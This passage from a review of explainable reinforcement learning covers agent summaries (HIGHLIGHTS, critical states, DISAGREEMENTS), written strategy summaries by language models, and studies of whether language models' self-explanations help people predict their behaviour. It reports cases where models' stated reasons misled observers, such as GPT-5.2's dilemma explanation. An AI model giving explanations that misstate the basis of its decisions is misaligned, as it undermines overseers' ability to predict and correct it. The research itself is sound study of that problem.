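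Huber and colleagues switched to the second measure for a different reason, which was that the lowest Q-value in a state may be meaningless. An agent that hardly ever tries an action has little experience with which to correct its Q-value. Amir and Amir's Pacman had at most four moves, and the program estimated Q-values from seven features of the game. The deep networks in the later study chose among nine joystick positions, several of which often do the same thing, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain positions. If the crossroads had a fifth action with a Q-value stuck at −50, its importance would rise from 8 to 60 because of a move the agent never considers, while the gap between the two best moves would still be 1.

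The new measure can also underrate important states when actions overlap. Suppose "left" and "up-left" both take Pacman along the escape route, so both are worth 10. The gap between the best and second-best actions is then zero, and a decisive moment is scored as trivial. Merging equivalent actions before calculating the gap would fix this, but someone would have to work out which actions are equivalent in each state. Even so, in Huber and colleagues' own study, summaries based on the new measure helped participants more than randomly chosen clips did.

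### The 2018 experiments

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, a comparison task that Huber and colleagues later adopted.

In the first experiment, 40 people compared each pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and the first clips recorded, which show what someone would see if they watched until they ran out of time. In the second experiment, another 48 people used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips.

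Amir and Amir report the differences in correctness as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was twice as high with one method as with the other. To give a sense of scale, the table also shows how often people would choose correctly with the better method if they were right 50% of the time with the other.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Correct, if the other method gave 50% | Pairs of agents with a clear difference |
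| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIGHLIGHTS and first clips | 12.09 | 92% | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, first experiment | 2.38 | 70% | 400 and 2,000 games |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, second experiment | 3.06 | 75% | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips | 5.15 | 84% | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2 | 81% | 200 and 400 games |

The first clips were especially misleading for the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games, which should have been the easiest pair. The stronger agent took more risks early on, and participants expected it to get caught.

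The diversity variant clearly beat the original only for the two weakest agents, which had the most similar scores. Huber and colleagues instead name the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games in their text, but their figure caption agrees with the 2018 paper. Participants often explained their choice by saying that the weaker agent got caught in its video or that the other one ate ghosts. Only the random summaries seem to have varied between participants, so this result may depend on which events happened to appear in a single video of each agent.

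In the second experiment, participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short video may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Participants tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than the simpler summaries, but this preference was statistically clear only for the strongest agent.

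The experiments did not test whether viewers could predict an agent's actions, which Amir and Amir suggested as a further measure.

### Critical states and when to take over

A person supervising an agent has to decide, state by state, whether to let it continue. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing them the agent's critical states, those in which acting at random would be much worse than acting well. A state is critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average by more than a chosen threshold t:

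max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The difference is 2.75 for the crossroads and 3.25 for the escape, so this measure ranks the escape narrowly first. Using the average also reduces the effect of a single meaningless Q-value, but does not remove it.

Huang and colleagues give a second definition of a critical state, for agents that choose their actions with some randomness. A state is critical if the agent's choice of action there has low entropy. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. But ordinary training often produces an agent that commits to one action in every state, which would make every state critical. They therefore trained their agents with an extra reward for acting randomly, so that the agents would be decisive only where it mattered. Even then, they found the definition based on Q-values more reliable.

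The viewer compares the states the agent treats as critical with those they would consider critical themselves. A self-driving car might treat an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, which suggests that it has learned something wrong. It might also fail to treat a person stepping into the road as critical, or treat that state as critical but take the wrong action.

To test whether people notice such errors, Huang and colleagues made up sets of critical states for Pong and showed them to some of their 72 participants. Others learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. Seeing a wrong action clearly lowered people's trust, but a missing critical state did not. The omission also made them only slightly more likely to take over in similar states, a difference that could be due to chance. This is unsurprising, because viewers have to notice that something is absent from a small selection.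 Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour still chose to take over in a critical state.

The main study used two simulated drivers, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The first crashed about once every 700 steps and the second about once every 640, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps for each driver, sorted them into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each group. Of 60 participants, a third saw these states, a third saw random states and a third watched a one-minute video.

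Only the people who saw critical states took over significantly more often from the worse driver than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better driver, but not significantly. They took over from both drivers less often than the other groups did, which may be only partly beneficial, since the worse driver failed in at least two of the test situations.

### Typical moments and bad moments

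Crucial moments say little about an agent's routine behaviour. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed several other grounds for choosing a clip:

| Kind of moment | How the program finds it |
| --- | --- |
| Frequent or infrequent | The agent visited the state especially often or rarely |
| Certain or uncertain | The agent nearly always took the same action there, or spread its choices evenly |
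| Maximum or minimum | The state is worth at least as much as every state that can follow it, or no more than any of them |
| Sequence | The most likely path from a minimum to a maximum |

They measure uncertainty as entropy divided by its maximum. If Pacman has four possible moves but only ever takes two of them, each half the time, the result is 0.5. Their program counts actions from training as well as later play, so it can also pick out states that were hard for the agent to learn.

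The study used three agents that played Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a road and then over a river, jumping between logs to reach lilypads. The first agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and it reached level 2. The third received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never reached a lilypad.

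The analysis covered 77 people, who thought they were watching human players. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, and rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared how the average ratings varied across the agents with the levels the agents reached and the lives they lost. In the results selected here, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

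| Clips shown | Error on reaching advanced levels | Error on needing help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent moments | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent moments | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries of frequent moments gave viewers an accurate idea of how far the agents would get but a very poor idea of which ones needed help. Infrequent moments had the opposite effect, and a mixture worked well for both questions. Adding more variety did not help. The summary with one clip of each kind produced large errors and the lowest confidence, perhaps because it confused people. A single sequence in which the agent got from a bad situation to a good one produced much smaller errors and the highest confidence.

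No summary revealed what was wrong with the agent that avoided water. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. Its behaviour was so limited that there was little to choose from, whichever selection rule was used.

### Showing where two agents disagree

The HIGHLIGHTS summaries of two good agents can look alike even if the agents play quite differently outside the moments shown. For example, both agents may rate a last-second escape from a ghost as their most important moment, and both may escape. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) addresses this with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which makes one summary for a pair of agents.

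One agent plays, and in every state the program checks what the other agent would have done. If their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps. The program records the result, returns to the state where their choices differed, and lets the first agent continue. The agents then swap roles, because the one in control determines which parts of the game they reach.

The program then ranks the disagreements by their consequences. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, and values a state by adding the two agents' estimates, V₁ and V₂. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the values of the states where the two paths end, e₁ and e₂:

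Importance = |V₁(e₁) + V₂(e₁) − V₁(e₂) − V₂(e₂)|

For example, if the agents value one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is 1.0. If they overtake a car on different sides but end up in the same place, the importance is zero. This measure avoids using clips on differences that don't change where the agents end up, but it depends on value estimates that may be wrong, especially if both agents make the same mistake.

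Amitai and Amir compared their summaries with HIGHLIGHTS in a study of 74 people, using three reasonably good Frogger agents. People who saw disagreements were significantly more likely to identify the better agent in all three pairs. Many people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. The two groups were about equally confident and satisfied.

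In a second study, 45 people watched simulated motorway driving and judged which of two cars gave more priority to things like speed or keeping its distance. For one pair of cars, people did significantly better with the new summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, they did somewhat worse with the new summaries on one question, though not significantly. In some of those summaries' clips, a car designed to keep its distance had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate.

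The Frogger result also has two possible causes. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on the same screen in the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS used a separate video for each. The side-by-side view might have helped regardless of what the clips contained.

Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, help to settle this, because their control videos also showed pairs of robots heading for the same goal. The robots had to cross a crowd of ten simulated people. Because they moved continuously, two robots would almost never choose exactly the same action, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. Du and colleagues instead used a program that varied the surroundings to find situations in which the robots acted differently and ended up far apart. It scored both the difference in actions and the distance between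 the robots, because opposite moves can cancel out over time and leave the robots looking much the same to a viewer.

With the chosen scenarios, participants picked the better robot in 114 of 120 cases (95%), compared with 65 of 120 (54%) for randomly generated ones, which is no better than guessing. When asked to rank all three robots, they got the order right 65% of the time with the chosen scenarios and 30% with the random ones, where guessing would succeed one time in six. The choice of scenario therefore matters even when both robots are on the same screen. However, the three robots were the same network at different stages of training, so one was better than another in a fairly simple sense. If two robots had different strengths, the scenario that separated them most might favour the one that is usually worse.

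### Unrepresentative clips

A summary made up of important moments is a biased sample of the agent's behaviour. If each of 50 games lasts 500 steps, HIGHLIGHTS picks its five clips from 25,000 states and shows 200 of them, less than 1%. Someone who sees Pacman caught in one of the five clips may conclude that he often gets caught, when it may have happened only once in the 50 games. Viewers also have to interpret the clips themselves, as they did with the frog on the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that viewers may extrapolate beyond the clips, and that expectations about how a normal player behaves can mislead them.

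The usual defence of showing selected clips is that a representative sample works worse. Random clips show what the agent normally does, but people who saw them were less able to pick the better Pacman agent. This is a good defence if the task is to choose an agent, since agents tend to win or lose at the important moments. It is less convincing if the viewer wants to predict what the agent will do next in an ordinary situation. The Frogger results also suggest that a summary can be accurate on one question and misleading on another.

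Designers could tell viewers how typical each clip is. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, say a summary should include the likelihood of each state. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on the agent's overall performance and short captions explaining why each clip was included. These ideas are sensible, but none of the experiments above tested them. The saliency maps that Huber and colleagues added to their clips don't show how common a situation is, and *From Actions to Words* replaced the clips with written descriptions.

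HIGHLIGHTS also has difficulty with badly trained agents because it relies on the agent's own Q-values. Such an agent may not recognise danger, and the summary will then leave out the moments a person would most want to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance values from several agents. Huang and colleagues, however, think the viewer should see an agent's mistaken idea of what matters. They suspect that an agent with senseless critical states will fail in new situations even if it performs well in training, but they leave the question open. The agent's own Q-values would be better than combined values for finding out what it has misunderstood, though combined values would be better for checking how it handles known dangers.

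### Asking about a particular behaviour

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier tool, ASQ-IT, that lets viewers choose what to see by specifying how a scene should start and end. For example, a viewer can ask for scenes in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The program then plays matching clips.

Some patterns can't be seen in any single clip. In Rachum and colleagues' example, a music service plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, so explaining any one decision would not reveal the fault, which is how often the song plays. Five clips might not include the song, and a clip that did would look normal.

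Their proposal, behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning or BXRL, starts by defining the behaviour as a number. A behaviour measure is any function that takes a policy and returns a number, with higher values meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. For example, a researcher can measure tailgating by collecting situations in which a car is close to the one in front and averaging the car's probability of not slowing down. If the probabilities of slowing down in three such situations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the measure is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7. A contrastive measure subtracts the probability of one action from that of another in the same situation.

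The calculation needs only the policy's action probabilities in a fixed set of situations, so it can be done without running the simulator again. Researchers can also use it to calculate how a small change in the network would affect the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues describe how they could adapt three existing methods to use this calculation. One would find the training experiences that strengthened the behaviour, another would use Shapley values to find the features it depends on, and the third would look for the smallest change to the policy that would reduce the behaviour.

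They have not implemented any of these methods, but they provide a driving simulator and an example measure. The measure is the average probability of taking the car's actions in six situations where it crashed two steps later.

A measure would correct some of the bias in a handful of clips, since it can cover thousands of situations and weight each one properly. But someone still has to choose the situations, and a poor choice can mislead. If a measure of overtaking includes only cars 20 metres behind another vehicle, a car that always pulls out at 10 metres will score low. A high score for tailgating also doesn't show how often the car gets close to another in the first place.

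BXRL also requires people to know what they are looking for. Rachum and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Rishav and colleagues that finds recurring patterns automatically and uses them to explain individual actions, but users cannot ask it about a pattern they choose themselves. Clips can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. A developer might notice tailgating in a HIGHLIGHTS video, then use a behaviour measure to check whether it is a habit or a single incident. Rachum and colleagues say it is still an open question whether explanations of such habits would help people understand agents or make better decisions.

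## Written explanations produced by language models

Viewers have to work out for themselves what a set of clips has in common, and a behaviour measure covers only behaviour someone thought to define. A language model can do some of this work by reading a record of what an agent did and describing its strategy in writing. The reader then gets a sentence such as "It heads for the closest power pill when a ghost is near" instead of five videos of Pacman doing so.

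### From a log to a summary

SySLLM, the method in *From Actions to Words*, produces such descriptions. The researchers tried it mostly in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of them, Unlock, the agent has to find a key and use it to open a door. The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent for 50 episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task.
2. Translate what the agent sees and does at every step into words, using fixed rules. A caption might place a locked door straight ahead and a key to the left, and give the action as "move forward".
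3. Log the captions in order, with the reward collected so far and the number of the episode.
4. Give the log to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a description of the task and instructions to write a concise summary of the agent's policy.
5. Generate ten drafts in this way and choose one.

For the last step, a second model turns each draft into a long list of numbers, so that drafts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the ten lists and measures how far each draft is from the average:

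dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

Here φ(Tᵢ) is the list for draft i, and c is the average. The program picks the draft that is fifth closest to the average. *From Actions to Words* explains this choice as a compromise, because drafts near the average tend to make general statements, while those further away include details that apply only in particular situations.

This procedure finds a typical draft, which may not be correct. The program never compares a draft with the log, so a mistake that appears in all ten will remain.

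The captions also limit what the summary can contain. For the Breakout agents that relied on hint pixels at the top of the screen, a captioner that described only the ball, the paddle and the bricks would leave the hints out of the log. The language model would then probably write that the agent follows the ball.

Long logs cause another problem, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers reached this limit in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with only five logged episodes per agent. The language model therefore summarised each episode separately and then summarised the summaries. The episode summaries could omit a pattern that is noticeable only across episodes, like the song that the music service played too often, because it looks like a minor detail in any single episode.

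### Checking the summaries with experts

Six graduate students with experience training agents watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote summaries, following much the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving 1 point for a match and 0.5 for a partial match.

Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the SySLLM summary. If an expert made six claims, and the summary contained four fully and one partly, recall would be 4.5/6 = 0.75. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted, including claims they had not made themselves but agreed with when they saw them.

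Across eight agents, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision 0.839. The six MiniGrid agents averaged 0.814 for recall and 0.819 for precision, and the two Crafter agents scored higher. The paper describes recall and precision as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the averages but not of every agent. Recall was 0.687 for the best of the Unlock agents, and precision was 0.769 for an agent that had to dodge moving obstacles. The Unlock agent's recall was 0.5 against one expert's summary and 0.917 against another's, so the two experts had noticed quite different things in the same video.

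These scores measure agreement with experts who watched a two-minute video, not whether the explanations are true of the agent. An expert may reject a correct claim because the behaviour didn't occur in the video, or accept a wrong one because it sounds right. Claims about purpose are especially hard to check this way, because the experts couldn't see the agent's purpose either.

The researchers also compared the summaries with performance figures, which works for some claims. According to one summary, the best Unlock agent usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, and its average was 20.25 steps. But the researchers also count the agent's 93% success rate as support for the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, even though an agent could succeed just as often by following the walls.

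### Purposes the log does not support

One summary described an agent that crosses a room with walls in it to reach a green square. All the experts who assessed this agent rejected the summary's claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

The log records what was in view and which move the agent made. It can show that the agent turned while next to a wall, but not that it turned in order to look at the wall. The word "checks" adds that purpose. The addition reads naturally because language models learn from text written by people, and people who turn towards a wall usually have a reason.

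It also changes what a reader will predict. A reader who believes the agent checks for walls will expect it to turn and look when a wall might be just out of sight, while one who thinks it turns only when its way is blocked will expect it to keep going. Experimenters could use the behavioural test for intention to decide between these explanations. If the agent turns to find out whether there is a wall, it should stop turning when it can already see one. Fifty ordinary episodes may not include enough situations that distinguish the two.

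The summary of an agent that chose its actions in Crafter at random has a similar fault. One point is headed "Predictable Behavior", and another mentions a lack of "learning from past failures". The agent had no strategy to improve, and nobody could predict its next action better than chance. It was predictable only in that it always did badly. The summary still had the highest precision of the eight, 0.929.

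Readers can compound the problem by treating a language model's guesses as facts about how the agent works. In the user study, one participant wrote that the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall to get through a maze. The summary of one agent mentioned a "right-wall method", but that agent was a trained neural network with no such code, and the language model had received only a log of its moves. Another participant praised the text for explaining why the agent sometimes turned for no apparent reason. The language model could only have guessed at the explanation, since the log contained no reasons.

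### Preferred, but no better for recognition

The user study compared SySLLM's text with video summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The 192 participants left after exclusions each watched a two-minute video of one agent's full episodes, then rated both kinds of summary on eight qualities, including clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The text scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. The average strength of preference was 5.97 in favour of the text, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference.

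The result for satisfaction is clear, though the order of events may have favoured the written summary. Participants had just watched the agent for two minutes, so the summary gave them something new, while the highlights were more video.

The matching task tested whether the summaries helped people recognise an agent. Each participant saw either text or video summaries and answered one question about each of the three Unlock agents: one that saw a 7 × 7 area, a short-sighted one that saw only 3 × 3, and one that moved at random. Both groups answered correctly more often than the one in three expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly for any agent.

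| Agent to identify | Odds ratio between text and video | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide view | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The three results fall on both sides of 1, so neither format was consistently better. Judging by the p-values, differences this large would often arise by chance even if the formats were equally good.

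However, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. With about 96 people in each group and 70% of answers correct, only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more would be detectable. The paper's claim that people did "equally well or better" with the text is therefore too strong.

For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

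### Restricting or training the writer

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also evaluated language-model explanations of trained agents. They say that such explanations must represent the agent's actual behaviour and the factors behind its decisions, and must link its actions to its objectives in a way that fits how the environment works. The claim about checking walls fails the first requirement, even though nothing about the environment rules it out.

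One way to prevent such claims is to limit what the language model can make up. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model interprets the user's question, but the explanation comes from a list of conditions that go with each action. For Pacman turning right, the conditions might be that a ghost is near and that the closest power pill is on the right. The researchers can then measure how well the conditions represent the recorded data. The list doesn't state the agent's purpose, so a reader who wants one has to infer it.

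Another approach is to train the language model to explain better. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) trained a model with rewards designed to reflect the variety of human judgements about what makes a good explanation. Both people and language models predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from its explanations than from those of models trained with standard methods. Unlike the SySLLM study, this one tested prediction directly. However, it compared training methods, so it doesn't show how much the explanations would help someone who has already watched the agent.

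*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a method that generates written rules while the agent is still learning. A language model helps write the rules, the agent learns a new policy guided by them, and the cycle repeats. The rules therefore influence the behaviour they describe, unlike a summary written afterwards. They may still be incomplete, because the method allows policies that a written rule cannot fully describe. The rules improved people's own performance on the tasks, but a person can learn to do a task well without being able to predict what the agent will do.

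### Agents that explain themselves

Agents that are themselves language models don't need a captioner, because they can write their own explanations. Although the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, the explanation may not describe how the network arrived at the answer.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed testing a language model's explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets an observer predict the model's answers to altered inputs. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer will expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says that they can't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though the model's answer about penguins is correct.

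They defined two measures:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation supports a prediction

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

If someone writes ten new questions, the explanation implies an answer to six of them, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other four questions don't count. Generality is also needed because an explanation can be precise but narrow. For example, "Eagles can fly" supports very few predictions, all about eagles.

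In the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that required several facts, and explained their answers. Language models wrote the altered questions, and people predicted how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would answer them. The people could use common sense to fill gaps, but had to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant. Average precision was about 80%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. But it also answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

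Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility and precision had a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the lack of a relationship. Training a model to write explanations that people like may not help them predict what the model will do.

The measure does detect very bad explanations. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. But the study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. Someone who saw only the first question and the model's answer might have predicted many of the other answers too.

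### Are they better than no explanation?

Three studies from 2026 include this comparison. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people and two language models predicted a model's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same researchers, a language model predicted three smaller models' answers to questions about short passages. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues used five language models to predict the decisions of 18 others. The table shows how much the explanations improved accuracy.

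| Study | Predictor | Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | 28 people | Both kinds below, from GPT-4 | 2 |
| | Stronger language model | Reasoning before the answer, or a justification after it | 15 to 16 on average |
| | Weaker language model | The same | 30 to 32 on average |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Language model | Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
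| | Language model | Justification after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | The model's own explanation | 4 to 11 |

With explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance if the answers were independent. Accuracy fell slightly for one of the seven types of altered question and did not change for another. The paper's summary, that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and models, fits the models' results much better than the people's. People's average confidence nevertheless rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

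Participants' comments suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on the new answer. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

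The larger gains came when language models made the predictions, and those results are a poor substitute for results with people. The predicting model agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of questions, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they had asked only which answer the explanation implied. The predicting models could also abstain when they had too little information, so some of their gain may come from explanations that led them to answer rather than abstain.

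### What the predicting models learned

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this by swapping explanations between models. Reasoning written by Llama 3, one of the three smaller models, raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 itself by 24 points and of predictions about the other two by an average of 18 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that was just as useful for predicting the other models.

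This information might, for example, be a fact about the passage. In one case, a model's reasoning noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor could then tell that the passage did not answer a question about when the Eastern office was founded, and that a competent model would say so. This fact is useful for prediction but is not an insight into how the model works.

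The same study tested whether fluent writing helps. The researchers used a separate method to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced the model's answer, and inserted it into a fixed template. This raised the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Naming the most influential word or phrase made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the evidence as one smooth sentence, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Fluency did not help the predictor here, and the rewriting seems to have lost some of the useful content.

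Mayne and colleagues also swapped explanations. Their 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made yes/no decisions about matters such as whether a patient had heart disease. The altered cases were similar ones from the same collections of data, with no more than two features different. To compare models that were easy to predict with ones that were hard, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

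normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain was between 11% and 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by another family's model that had given the same answer. In all five families tested, a model's own explanation was more useful, raising normalised gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so the other models' explanations provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit.

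Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, whereas a reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Explanations were much less useful for moral dilemmas overall (a normalised gain of 6%) than for questions about diabetes (43%).

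A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some wrong predictions are not caused by the explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for one of the models, even someone who always knew its most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of only 78%.

### Plans and accounts of a run

These studies all use single questions with short answers. An agent that carries out a long task can also show a plan before it starts or write a summary when it finishes. Such plans and summaries need somewhat different tests.

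A plan is a forecast of the agent's own actions, so researchers can compare it with the log. Suppose a travel-booking agent plans to search for flights under £200 and then book the cheapest. Someone who reads this plan can name the next action without understanding anything else about the agent, because the plan states it. A harder test would be to remove all the flights under £200 and ask the reader what the agent will do. The listed steps don't answer this, but a stated reason might, since an agent trying to stay within a £200 budget shouldn't book a flight for £250.

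A summary of a finished run raises the same problem as SySLLM's text. A reader can confirm from the log that the agent compared three flights, but not that it did so to save money. To test that reason, an experimenter could tell the agent that the price doesn't matter and see whether it still compares flights.

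## User studies of predicting an agent's next action

Saliency maps are simpler to test on an image classifier than on an agent, because a classifier gives one answer per picture. Even with classifiers, the maps give people limited help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi et al., 2020) found that people who saw them predicted a classifier's answers to new images correctly only about 60% of the time. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer et al.) tested the maps on agents, with plain screenshots as the control.

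The strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues is a fuller test with an agent because it compares saliency maps against no explanation and against a different kind of explanation. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports the study at greater length.

### Four groups and 14 decisions

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken an AI course, but 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The participants watched an agent control a tank in the middle of a map, with forts, towns and other tanks in the four quadrants around it. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health.

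| Group | People | Explanation after each decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 31 | None |
| Saliency | 31 | One row of saliency maps, each for one property, such as size or health |
| Rewards | 32 | Bars showing six kinds of predicted reward for each possible target |
| Everything | 30 | The bars and up to four rows of saliency maps |

At each decision, participants clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. A random choice of quadrant would be right 25% of the time.

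After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for extra insights and deducted some for misconceptions.

Only the Everything group described the agent significantly better than the control group did. The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where 100 meant a description included all four ideas. Scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who had not (p = 0.01). The advantage for people who had seen saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.09).

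The reward bars also revealed a fault. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its estimates still included penalties for those attacks after they had stopped. Eight participants noticed that it predicted unwarranted penalties, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of that would be only about 1 in 250. The evidence for a special benefit from saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen the maps, but that split could easily occur by chance.

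The predictions were much less consistent than the descriptions.

| Decisions | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without them |
| 10 and 12 | The Everything group did best, but no group did better than guessing |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group did best and the Everything group did worst |

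Decisions 3, 4 and 7 are the best evidence that reward bars can help with prediction. Each map contained an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless there was no other enemy. At decision 4, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, and most people expected the agent to defend it, but the agent attacked something else. The six kinds of reward covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks, so someone who had studied the bars could see why the agent ignored the tank. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and 13 of them had seen the bars, which is suggestive but could be luck.

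At decision 10, none of the 32 participants in the Rewards group predicted the agent's choice correctly, although about eight would have done so by guessing at random. They must have shared a wrong idea about the agent. One of them expected it to choose the large fort with the least health, but it chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies.

Anderson and colleagues report no overall test of prediction accuracy, because they think averaging such different situations would cancel out the effects. They found no sign that any group improved over the 14 decisions. This is disappointing because the explanations could help only with later decisions.

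### Was there too much information?

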